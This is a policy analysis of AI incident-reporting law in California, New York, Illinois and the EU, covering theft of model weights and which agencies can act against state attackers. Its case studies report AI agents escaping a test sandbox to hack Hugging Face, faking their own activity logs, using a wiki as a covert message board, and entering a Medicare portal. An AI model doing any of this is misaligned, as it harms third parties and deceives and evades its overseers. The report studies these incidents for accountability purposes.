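A count of zero is only weak evidence that no theft occurred. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone stole a frontier model's weights during the year, developers notice half of such thefts, and one in 50 noticed thefts leads to an injury that the developer learns about and reports. A theft then has a 1% chance of producing a report, so a count of zero lowers the probability of a theft only from 20% to 19.8%. If the law required developers to report every theft they noticed, a count of zero would lower it to about 11%. These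 numbers are also invented, but the gap between the two results would stay large unless thefts often led to injuries soon afterward and developers found out about them.

ENISA's figures contain a real example of this problem. In 2024, 178 of the 188 incidents in its mandatory telecom reports were outages. Among the 15 malicious acts, the leading causes were cut cables, arson and cable theft. Naydenov and colleagues attribute only 2% of 114 malicious incidents over 13 years, or two or three cases, to attackers exploiting a software weakness.

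*2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025), a set of slides for ENISA, counts 30 cybersecurity incidents in 2024 from open sources. It lists four cyberespionage groups among the threats to the sector, including Salt Typhoon, which US officials have linked to China. Someone who read only the mandatory reports might conclude that spies had little interest in European telecoms. The 30 incidents also include attacks by criminals and activists, and some may overlap with the mandatory reports. But rules built around outages will tend to miss spying that causes none, such as the quiet copying of call records, just as rules built around injuries will tend to miss the theft of model weights.

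A count of zero would be more informative about deception by AI models, because deception can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, and because developers control the systems where it would happen and have reasons to watch for it. The count would still depend on how each company judged the increase in catastrophic risk.

An office could make a count of zero easier to interpret by publishing how many reports and tips it received, how many it had not reviewed, and how many it decided were not critical safety incidents. It could also state whether it had left out an incident for national security reasons. Without that statement, a reader can't distinguish a year without incidents from a year in which the office had to withhold the only incident. The laws require developers to describe what they redact from their published safety documents, but they don't require the offices to do the same in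 their summaries.

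## Do reports reach agencies that can act against a state attacker?

An incident report can reach an agency that can act against a foreign attacker, but usually someone has to choose to send it there. Reports go to US state agencies and a department of the European Commission, while mostly national governments have the power to pursue a foreign government's hackers. California has the most direct route, because the FBI has a seat in the state cyber center whose web page hosts the reporting portal.

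### What acting against a state attacker involves

If a foreign state broke into an AI company's systems, Hamza Chaudhry would expect US officials to give the intruders a threat-group name and eventually respond with "an indictment or sanctions". Chaudhry, who leads AI and national security work at the Future of Life Institute, was answering a question from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED for *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

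Those public measures come late. A fast report helps most with tracing the intruder, which starts from the victim's logs. The logs show which computers the intruder connected from, often rented servers in several countries. Investigators ask the rental companies who paid for them. A developer can't demand those records, but federal law lets investigators order a US provider to preserve them for 90 days while the investigators apply for a warrant. They can request another 90 days.

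| Action | United States | Europe | What investigators or officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the intruder | FBI, with the NSA on foreign networks | National police and intelligence services, with help from Europol | Logs, malicious software, server addresses |
| Warning other developers | CISA, FBI, NSA | National incident response teams | The intruder's methods |
| Seizing servers or web domains | FBI and Justice Department, with a court order | National police and prosecutors | Addresses, and evidence for a judge |
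| Indictment | Justice Department | National prosecutors | Evidence against particular people |
| Sanctions | Treasury | The Council of the EU | Evidence linking a person or organization to the attack |
| Public attribution | White House and federal agencies | National governments, or the EU jointly | Enough confidence to name a state |
| Intelligence operations | NSA, CIA and the military's Cyber Command | Member states' services | A target, and knowledge of what the thief took |

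A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of pursuing intruders and gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, the job of helping victims and protecting others at risk. CISA can warn a company and help it repair its network, but it can't arrest anyone.

The main federal legal tools don't require an injury. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. A January 2023 law also directs the President to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security, though he can waive the sanctions. A theft of model weights can therefore be a serious federal crime even when no state law requires the developer to report it.

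Prosecutions and operations to disrupt attackers' tools have had mixed results against states. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. But in 2018 Belgium arrested a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. Authorities can also disrupt an attacker's tools without arresting anyone. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court orders to delete a Chinese state-backed group's malware from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

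In the EU, each member state is responsible for its own national security. Europol can connect cases in different countries and analyze evidence, but only national officers can make arrests. The Council, where the member states' ministers meet, can freeze a hacker's assets and ban them from traveling to the EU if the governments agree unanimously. Its first cyber sanctions, in 2020, targeted, among others, a Chinese company linked to Cloud Hopper, a campaign that stole commercial data from multinationals. Under the sanctions rules, the seriousness of an attack depends partly on the nature of the stolen data, and attacks on countries outside the EU can qualify. The theft of an American company's model weights could therefore, in principle, lead to European sanctions.

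A delay of a few weeks matters much more for tracing the intruder and warning other developers than for an indictment or a sanctions decision, which may take years. Rental companies delete records, and the intruder may already be inside another developer's network.

### California's route

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) has been in statute since 2018. The current text, in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025), lists 16 member organizations and lets the director of emergency services add more. Four of the 16 are federal: the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. The NSA and the Treasury aren't listed. The state members include the Highway Patrol, the Military Department, the Attorney General's office and the State Threat Assessment Center.

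The law therefore gives federal investigators a seat at the center, and they seem to take part in practice. Techwire, a news site on government technology, names representatives of the FBI and Homeland Security among the center's partners. It adds that the center may first respond to an incident through one of five regional fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal officers pool information about threats. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes the center as a collaboration between Cal OES and three other state bodies: the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. This suggests that state staff do most of the daily work.

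For a report on a deadly weight breach, the route has four steps:

1. The developer files through the portal within 15 days of discovering the incident.
2. Cal OES staff review the report, with no deadline for doing so.
3. An official decides to tell the FBI, after considering the trade-secret and security risks.
4. The FBI's representative passes the information to a field office, where agents decide whether to investigate.

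The third step is the uncertain one, because SB 53 gives the report to Cal OES, not to every member of the center. An FBI agent who works there is still a federal employee, so showing them the report is arguably the same as sending it to the federal government. Cal OES may do that, but it doesn't have to. Having the FBI at the center still helps, because Cal OES staff already know whom to call, and a short conversation can replace a formal request between two governments.

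The center's own statute may require more sharing than SB 53 does. It requires the center to work closely with the state's threat assessment system and with a Homeland Security unit that is now part of CISA, "including sharing cyber threat information" that comes from private companies. On a natural reading, the center must share the technical contents of a developer's report, such as the addresses the intruder used, even though sending the report itself is optional. The wording isn't limited to incidents in which someone died, so it could also cover a below-threshold report.

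Cal OES's lawyers could dispute this reading. SB 53 is the more specific law on AI incident reports, and the center's statute also requires it to preserve business confidentiality when it shares information. That statute sets no deadline for sharing. Still, an official who wanted to tell CISA about a silent theft would have good legal grounds to do so.

The same statute requires the center to warn government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. If the center treated other AI developers as partners, it could warn them about the intruder's methods without sending them the victim's report.

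The California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the center has to write by 1 January 2027, could instead keep evidence from the FBI. Information about threats or defenses that a company shares under the Playbook may go only to approved state employees and state contractors, "notwithstanding any other law", which excludes an FBI agent at the center. If a developer used the Playbook to protect its technical evidence from the public, the center might also have to withhold that evidence from the FBI, the agency best able to trace the intruder. The developer can avoid this by sending the FBI its own copy, since the restriction probably doesn't cover what a company does with its own logs.

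The Playbook could also produce some reports that SB 53 doesn't. It must include mandatory mechanisms for state contractors and vendors to share threats to the AI services they supply to California. If a developer sold the state access to a model and a foreign intelligence service copied the model's weights, the developer might have to tell a state office even though nobody was hurt. It is debatable whether a stolen copy counts as a threat "regarding" the service, because the service itself would keep working. The mandatory mechanisms wouldn't cover an unreleased model the state had never bought. The confidentiality rule might also prevent the state office that learned of the theft from telling the FBI.

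### New York, Illinois and the AI Office

In New York, DIGIT has already opened its portal, according to National Law Review. Once the reporting duties begin, a report will reach other agencies only if DIGIT reviews it and decides to forward it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) includes the need to coordinate with other agencies among its factors, which gives officials a clear reason to call the FBI. But the RAISE Act gives no federal agency a place in DIGIT. DIGIT could send a report to the State Police's intelligence center, which works with federal agencies, but it would first have to recognize that a deadly incident began with an espionage case.

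DIGIT's parent department examines whether banks in New York follow US sanctions, so its staff know the Treasury office that imposes them. That connection would help late in a case, once someone had identified the attacker, but DIGIT needs the FBI early on.

Illinois is slightly better placed. One of the two offices that receive reports handles both emergency management and homeland security, so its staff should recognize a foreign intrusion and know whom to tell. The other is the Attorney General's, and either office can tell the federal government if the other hesitates. But each may assume the other has already done so, and the act the General Assembly passed doesn't make either one responsible for it. The state's fusion center, which the State Police run, has no role under the act.

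In Brussels, the AI Office needs help from a national government for almost every action in the table. A report on a weight breach could travel like this:

1. The provider tells the AI Office.
2. AI Office staff decide which member state has an interest, for example because the intruder rented servers there.
3. They find a legal basis for sharing confidential details with that state's authorities.
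4. National police, an intelligence service or an incident response team takes up the case.
5. If investigators identify the attacker, a government or the EU's foreign policy chief can propose sanctions to the Council.

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also handles cybersecurity policy, and the Commission attends the network of national incident response teams as an observer. AI Office staff therefore have colleagues who know whom to contact in each country. The national teams can warn European companies and help them look for the same intruder, but they don't prosecute or spy.

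EU cybersecurity law may get some companies' reports to authorities faster. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers to give a national response team or other authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A 2024 implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it exposes the provider's trade secrets. A cloud company that also develops frontier models might therefore have to report a theft of weights if the breach affected a service it offers in Europe. A developer that only sells access to its own models could argue that it isn't a cloud provider, and any developer could argue that copying weights stored in California didn't affect a European service.

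### The 24-hour notice

The state laws require only one notice that may go straight to law enforcement, and it is for emergencies. A developer that learns such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell "an authority". California's text, as Counsel Stack reprints it, includes "any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction", and New York and Illinois use the same words. The FBI plainly qualifies because it has jurisdiction over computer intrusions across the country.

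Under this rule, a developer can warn an agency directly, without waiting for the receiving office to decide whether to forward a report. Suppose thieves use a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. If the developer then learns that the attackers have access to computers at two more hospitals, it has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. It could call the FBI, whether or not Cal OES or DIGIT has been told.

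The developer chooses whom to tell, though, and one authority appears to be enough. The choice must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", so a developer would find it hard to defend reporting a foreign intrusion to a small-town police department. Reporting it to the San Francisco police would be easier to defend, but they have no power over foreign servers and would have to contact the FBI themselves. The laws also don't specify what the notice must contain, so a developer could describe the danger to the hospitals and leave out its suspicion that a foreign government took the weights.

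The phrase "as required by law", which follows the test of what is appropriate, could also let a developer argue that it has to notify an authority only if some other law already requires it. That reading would make the emergency rule almost redundant, so a court would probably reject it and treat the phrase as a reminder to follow any other reporting rules that apply.

It is also unclear whether the receiving office gets its own report in an emergency. In California and New York, the ordinary duty to report is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary one. The better reading is that the emergency rule adds a shorter deadline, because the offices are supposed to review incidents and count them in their yearly summaries. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving out "subject to".

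For the theft of model weights, the greater limit is that someone must already have been hurt and there must be an imminent danger of further harm. If a foreign laboratory were slowly using a stolen model to design a pathogen, neither condition would be met until very late.

### Reporting directly to federal agencies

A developer doesn't need a state office's help to reach the federal government. It can call an FBI field office the day it finds an intruder, even if no law requires a report. The main federal law meant to encourage this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also covers sharing between companies, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. (Its usual abbreviation, CISA 2015, is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.)

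Besides restricting public access and regulatory use, the Act limits companies' liability for sharing and preserves their legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* reports that the Act also protects companies from antitrust claims. This protection matters when rivals warn each other, because lawyers may otherwise worry about competitors exchanging confidential information.

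The limits on regulators don't apply to criminal investigators. Federal agencies may use the data to investigate and prosecute hacking, espionage and trade-secret theft. A developer can therefore help the FBI pursue a foreign intelligence service without giving a regulator ready-made evidence of the developer's own weak security.

Unlike the three state AI laws, the Act also makes onward sharing automatic. Threat data that companies submit through Homeland Security's electronic system must go on to the departments of Defense (which includes the NSA), Justice (which includes the FBI), Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and to the Director of National Intelligence. A company generally has to use Homeland Security's process to get the liability protection when it shares with the federal government. If it phones the FBI instead, it may lose that protection but keeps others, such as the public-records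 exemption.

The automatic system suits short technical records, such as the address of a server the intruder used, but not an account of which model the intruder copied and why that model is dangerous. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found that the volume of threat data in the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. After a theft of weights, a developer would do better to submit the technical data through the system and phone the FBI with the rest.

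The Act's definitions may also leave gaps for AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that they could cover much of what AI companies need (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought Congress should update them to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Theft of model weights fits the current wording better, though an assessment of what the stolen model could do is harder to fit.

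It is also unclear how long the Act will last. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the latest extension runs through 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when the industry coalition wrote in November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the renewal to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

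The recent extensions came in government funding bills. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators in early December were discussing a funding bill that would last into late March, but the article did not mention the Act. If the Act lapses again, companies can still report crimes to the FBI, and data they shared earlier stays protected, but anything new they share would not get the Act's special protections. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, though he thought the uncertainty might deter newcomers. These could include an AI developer setting up its first arrangement with the government.

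The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests AI models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. It can't investigate a crime, order anyone to preserve evidence or impose sanctions, so a developer that told only CAISI about a theft would be relying on someone there to call the FBI. Intelligence agencies would also need to know what a foreign service can now do with the stolen model, and CAISI could help because its staff may have tested that model or a similar one.

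Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened in July 2026, handles software vulnerabilities that AI models discover rather than frontier AI security incidents. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that it follows from an executive order President Trump signed in June. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the order also gave the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office a part in setting it up.

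Several agencies that could act against a state attacker therefore already take part in Gold Eagle. But its task is to check reported flaws, avoid duplicate work and get patches to users. If intruders reached the weights through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer could help protect others by reporting the flaw to Gold Eagle, without mentioning that anyone had used it or stolen anything.

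Gold also reported that the June order calls for a system in which companies submit advanced models for federal review before release. If that system works as planned, the government may already know what a model can do by the time it is stolen, but the review wouldn't reveal the theft.

The federal government has not settled which agency should lead on AI security. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports that CISA has no place on a White House AI task force and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure companies without it. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report proposing that CISA lead the protection of models and data centers. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA's alerts had become less frequent, which he attributed to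 cuts in staff and money.

A developer has good reasons to call the FBI. Agents can preserve evidence abroad, may recognize the intruder from other cases, and can ask the NSA for help. But a developer may hesitate because agents may want to keep watching an intruder the company wants to shut out, and because a criminal case could eventually put embarrassing details in court. The decision is up to the company, and many will decide that the help is worth it after a theft by a foreign state.

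### A theft in San Francisco

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer confirms that a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights from its servers in San Francisco. Nobody is hurt. The company sells the model in all three states and in Europe, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Regime | Is a report due? | Who holds it? | What must happen before an agency able to act hears |
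|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers one to Cal OES | The developer volunteers a report, and Cal OES tells a federal partner |
| New York | No | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers one to DIGIT | The developer volunteers a report, and DIGIT forwards it |
| Illinois | No | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers one | The developer volunteers a report, and either office forwards it |
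| EU AI Act alone | Doubtful | The AI Office, if the provider reports | The provider accepts that the theft counts as serious harm to property, and the AI Office finds a lawful way to share |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within five days | The AI Office | The AI Office shares details with a member state, or has an arrangement with a suitable US regulator |
| US federal law | No general duty | The FBI or another agency, if the developer calls | The developer calls |

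The answers for the states all follow from the injury condition, which for New York is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. The federal answer could change for some companies, because CISA is finishing a reporting rule for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law. By October 2026, the rule had gone to the White House for review, and it will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

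The only report that is probably due therefore goes to the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Act limits exchanges with countries outside the EU, so the Office can't easily send the report's confidential details to the FBI. A European police force could pursue the case if the intruder used servers in its country, and could contact the FBI through normal police channels. But the AI Office could get the same result faster by asking the developer whether it has called the FBI, because the company is free to share its own information and asking reveals nothing to anyone else.

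If the stolen model had never gone on sale, even the duty to report in Europe would be uncertain. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so the developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an internal model. The company might then have no clear duty to tell any of these authorities that a foreign service had stolen its most advanced system.

A federal agency might learn of the theft without a report. The NSA could notice the stolen files on a foreign network, or the FBI could find the company's name while investigating another victim. In many espionage cases, the company learns of the breach from the FBI. This makes a missing report less serious, but it can't be relied on, because a careful foreign service will try to hide the theft from American intelligence as well as from the developer.

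Now suppose that thieves use the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies on 1 July, and the developer connects the death to the stolen copy on 10 July. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 13 July and to California by 25 July. If more patients are in imminent danger, it must also warn an appropriate authority by 11 July, 132 days after it confirmed the theft. If it had not called the FBI in March, agents would be asking for the intruder's server records more than four months late, and the rental companies might no longer have them.

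## Who was told about the incidents of 2023 to 2026?

Authorities learned of the best-known AI security incidents from 2023 to 2026 mainly because a company chose to tell them. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about a 2023 break-in to its internal messaging system. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, the victim went to law enforcement before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. California officials said the law didn't require a report. None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how a developer would handle one.

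### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

According to the newspaper, executives did not disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not see a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

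The first reason explains why OpenAI didn't warn its customers. The second is a poor reason not to call the FBI, because a company often can't tell from its own logs whether an intruder works for a government. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but it ruled out a foreign government without asking the FBI, which was best able to check.

The three state laws would leave OpenAI with the same choice today, because the hacker took no weights and injured nobody.

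### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The main dates are:

- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.
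- **Weekend of 11 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and shut it down.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, without knowing whose agents were behind it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **31 July:** European Commission officials said OpenAI had already briefed them.
- **10 August:** A Cal OES official testified that California's reporting law did not cover the incident.

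Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI took a week to realize its models were behind the attack, and realized it only after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and the public. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The statement as reported doesn't name the agencies or give the date OpenAI contacted them.

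If California's law had covered the incident, OpenAI and the state could have disagreed about the deadline, which is 15 days from discovery. If discovery was on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. If discovery was when OpenAI connected the attack with its models, between 16 and 21 July, the report would have been due between 31 July and 5 August. The later dates are easier to defend for the attack itself, but a regulator could argue that the suspicious activity in June was part of the incident.

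Outsiders have little independent evidence on what OpenAI knew before the attack. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate, but their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which could examine these matters.

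### Why Cal OES said no report was due

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's answer is clearly right for the categories that require an injury or a catastrophe. It is more debatable for the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, broke that category into three parts in July:

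- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. They thought this was possible but couldn't tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". They thought the incident arguably qualified, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
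- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest part to satisfy, since the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

KQED reads the second part more strictly and writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because a hacking test isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its own developer.

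The evidence on the first part became stronger about two weeks after Snow testified, when METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deception than a model using every available way to solve a task. OpenAI could still reasonably argue under the third part that no report was due. But Cal OES reached its view before the independent investigators had published, and neither the testimony nor the later statement, as Mission Local quotes them, explains how the office applied the deception test.

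Cal OES does not appear to have published how many critical safety incident reports it has received. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero wouldn't show that companies were breaking the law, because the law requires so few reports. California's first annual summary should provide a figure.

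### What the AI Office received

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each told the European Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to an official in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack after 16 July and announced it on 21 July, so by the official's account the Commission learned of it between those dates.

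But a briefing is not necessarily a serious-incident report under Article 55 of the AI Act. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office, and argues that the Act required a report. Public accounts don't confirm that OpenAI filed a formal one. The Commission has been clearer about two other incidents.

The first involved DseWiki, a German site that software developers edit together. Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made 14,666 edits to the site between 11 May and 2 July 2026, using it as a message board. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

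Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. It could have come within days of OpenAI learning about the edits, or only after reporters started asking. Without the date, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline. The company may also have learned of the edits late, since The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered them.

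The second incident is known as RubyGems, which is also the name of a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. In September a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no official report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

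The Act may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes it as unsettled how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting duty. The Next Web also points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But a Commission representative told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

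The Commission's view fits the real-world exception, because a test that reaches another company's live servers has real-world effects even if nobody planned them. But the exception was plausibly written for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep this one inside. OpenAI also named a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it distinguished from the pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model's part in the attack.

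A developer might also cite the exemption if someone stole an unreleased model from storage, but its argument would be weaker than OpenAI's in this case, since theft by outsiders isn't research or testing.

### What the Commission asked the companies

The Commission can use its enforcement powers to demand information from providers without waiting for incident reports. By 26 August 2026 it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

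The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv, says they asked about:

- digital and physical safeguards;
- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- the access that outside evaluators get;
- how companies monitor a model after release.

The question about theft directly concerns model weights and doesn't depend on an injury, so the AI Office may learn more about weight security from these answers than from incident reports. But Nemko Digital describes the question as being about prevention, so a company could answer it fully without mentioning a past theft.

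The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the original 30 or received separate letters later.

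According to Hardwareluxx, Euronews reported that the Commission had found the information the two companies volunteered insufficient. Officials wanted more even though OpenAI had briefed the Commission early and published its own account. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's work as an investigation of both companies. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a violation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

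### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August 2026 and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

Either delay would have exceeded New York's 72-hour deadline and the five-day deadline in the EU's Code, if those rules had applied. SB 53 didn't require a report because, as far as is known, nobody was hurt. Australia's privacy law requires organizations to give notice of serious breaches of personal data they hold, so the duty falls on the organization whose records were exposed, not on the company whose agent got in. If that organization hasn't noticed the intrusion, it may depend on the AI company to tell it.

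### How the news got out

The table compares how authorities heard about the incidents and whether the developer filed a formal report under an AI law.

| Incident | How authorities heard | Formal report under an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging system, 2023 | OpenAI did not tell the FBI | None of these duties existed yet |
| Hugging Face | The victim told law enforcement. OpenAI briefed the Commission and says it spoke to law enforcement | Not required in California, according to Cal OES. Unconfirmed in the EU |
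| Anthropic's intrusions | Anthropic briefed the Commission before going public on 30 July 2026 | Unconfirmed in the EU |
| DseWiki | OpenAI reported it to the Commission by 7 September 2026 | Yes, in the EU |
| RubyGems | The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI by September 2026 | No, as of September |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September 2026 | None known |

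The public has learned almost nothing from legal reports. The one report that the Commission has confirmed became known only after researchers and journalists exposed the incident. But this comparison is somewhat unfair, because legal reports are confidential. A developer could have filed a prompt and thorough report on an incident that nobody outside the Commission has heard of, and it wouldn't appear in the table.

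Voluntary disclosure has produced more detail and helped uncover other incidents. The Hugging Face attack apparently prompted Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had broken into three organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have led those companies to look.

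But a company that discloses voluntarily decides what to leave out, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside investigation. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer that discloses nothing may have had no incidents, or it may be avoiding the scrutiny that OpenAI faced.

Victims and outsiders supplied the information that companies had missed or kept private. Hugging Face disclosed its attack before OpenAI had made the connection, researchers found the edits to DseWiki, and journalists revealed the 2023 break-in. All three channels depend on an outsider noticing something or an insider talking.

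These cases are too few to show how often developers report incidents. Seven incidents or groups of incidents from 2026 appear in the sources: the five in the table, Meta's breakout, and another OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Commission has confirmed a formal report for one of them. The seven aren't a random sample, because they include only incidents that became public, and most involve a single company. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval for the share of incidents that lead to a confirmed report would run from less than 1% to about 58%.

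A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The Hugging Face attack shows that a frontier model can break into another company without triggering California's reporting duty, as Cal OES interprets it. The 2023 break-in shows that a leading developer can keep an intrusion from the FBI and the public for more than a year.

The 2023 break-in is probably a better guide than the Hugging Face attack to who would be told about a theft of model weights, even though it was much less serious. In the Hugging Face attack, another company had its own reasons to call the police. When someone steals a model's weights, the developer is the victim, so there may be nobody else to report it.

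Sometimes the public learns of a theft because the thief publishes what was stolen. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them on the internet, where anyone could download them. The leak wouldn't count as a frontier weight breach under the state laws, because Meta had trained the largest version with less than 1% of the computing that now defines a frontier model. A foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

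## Would wider sharing or stricter secrecy work better?

Sharing an incident report more widely lets more people act on it, but the developer may then put less in it. Two American systems, one for aviation and one for critical infrastructure, offer some evidence about the four main positions on who should see the reports.

### Four positions

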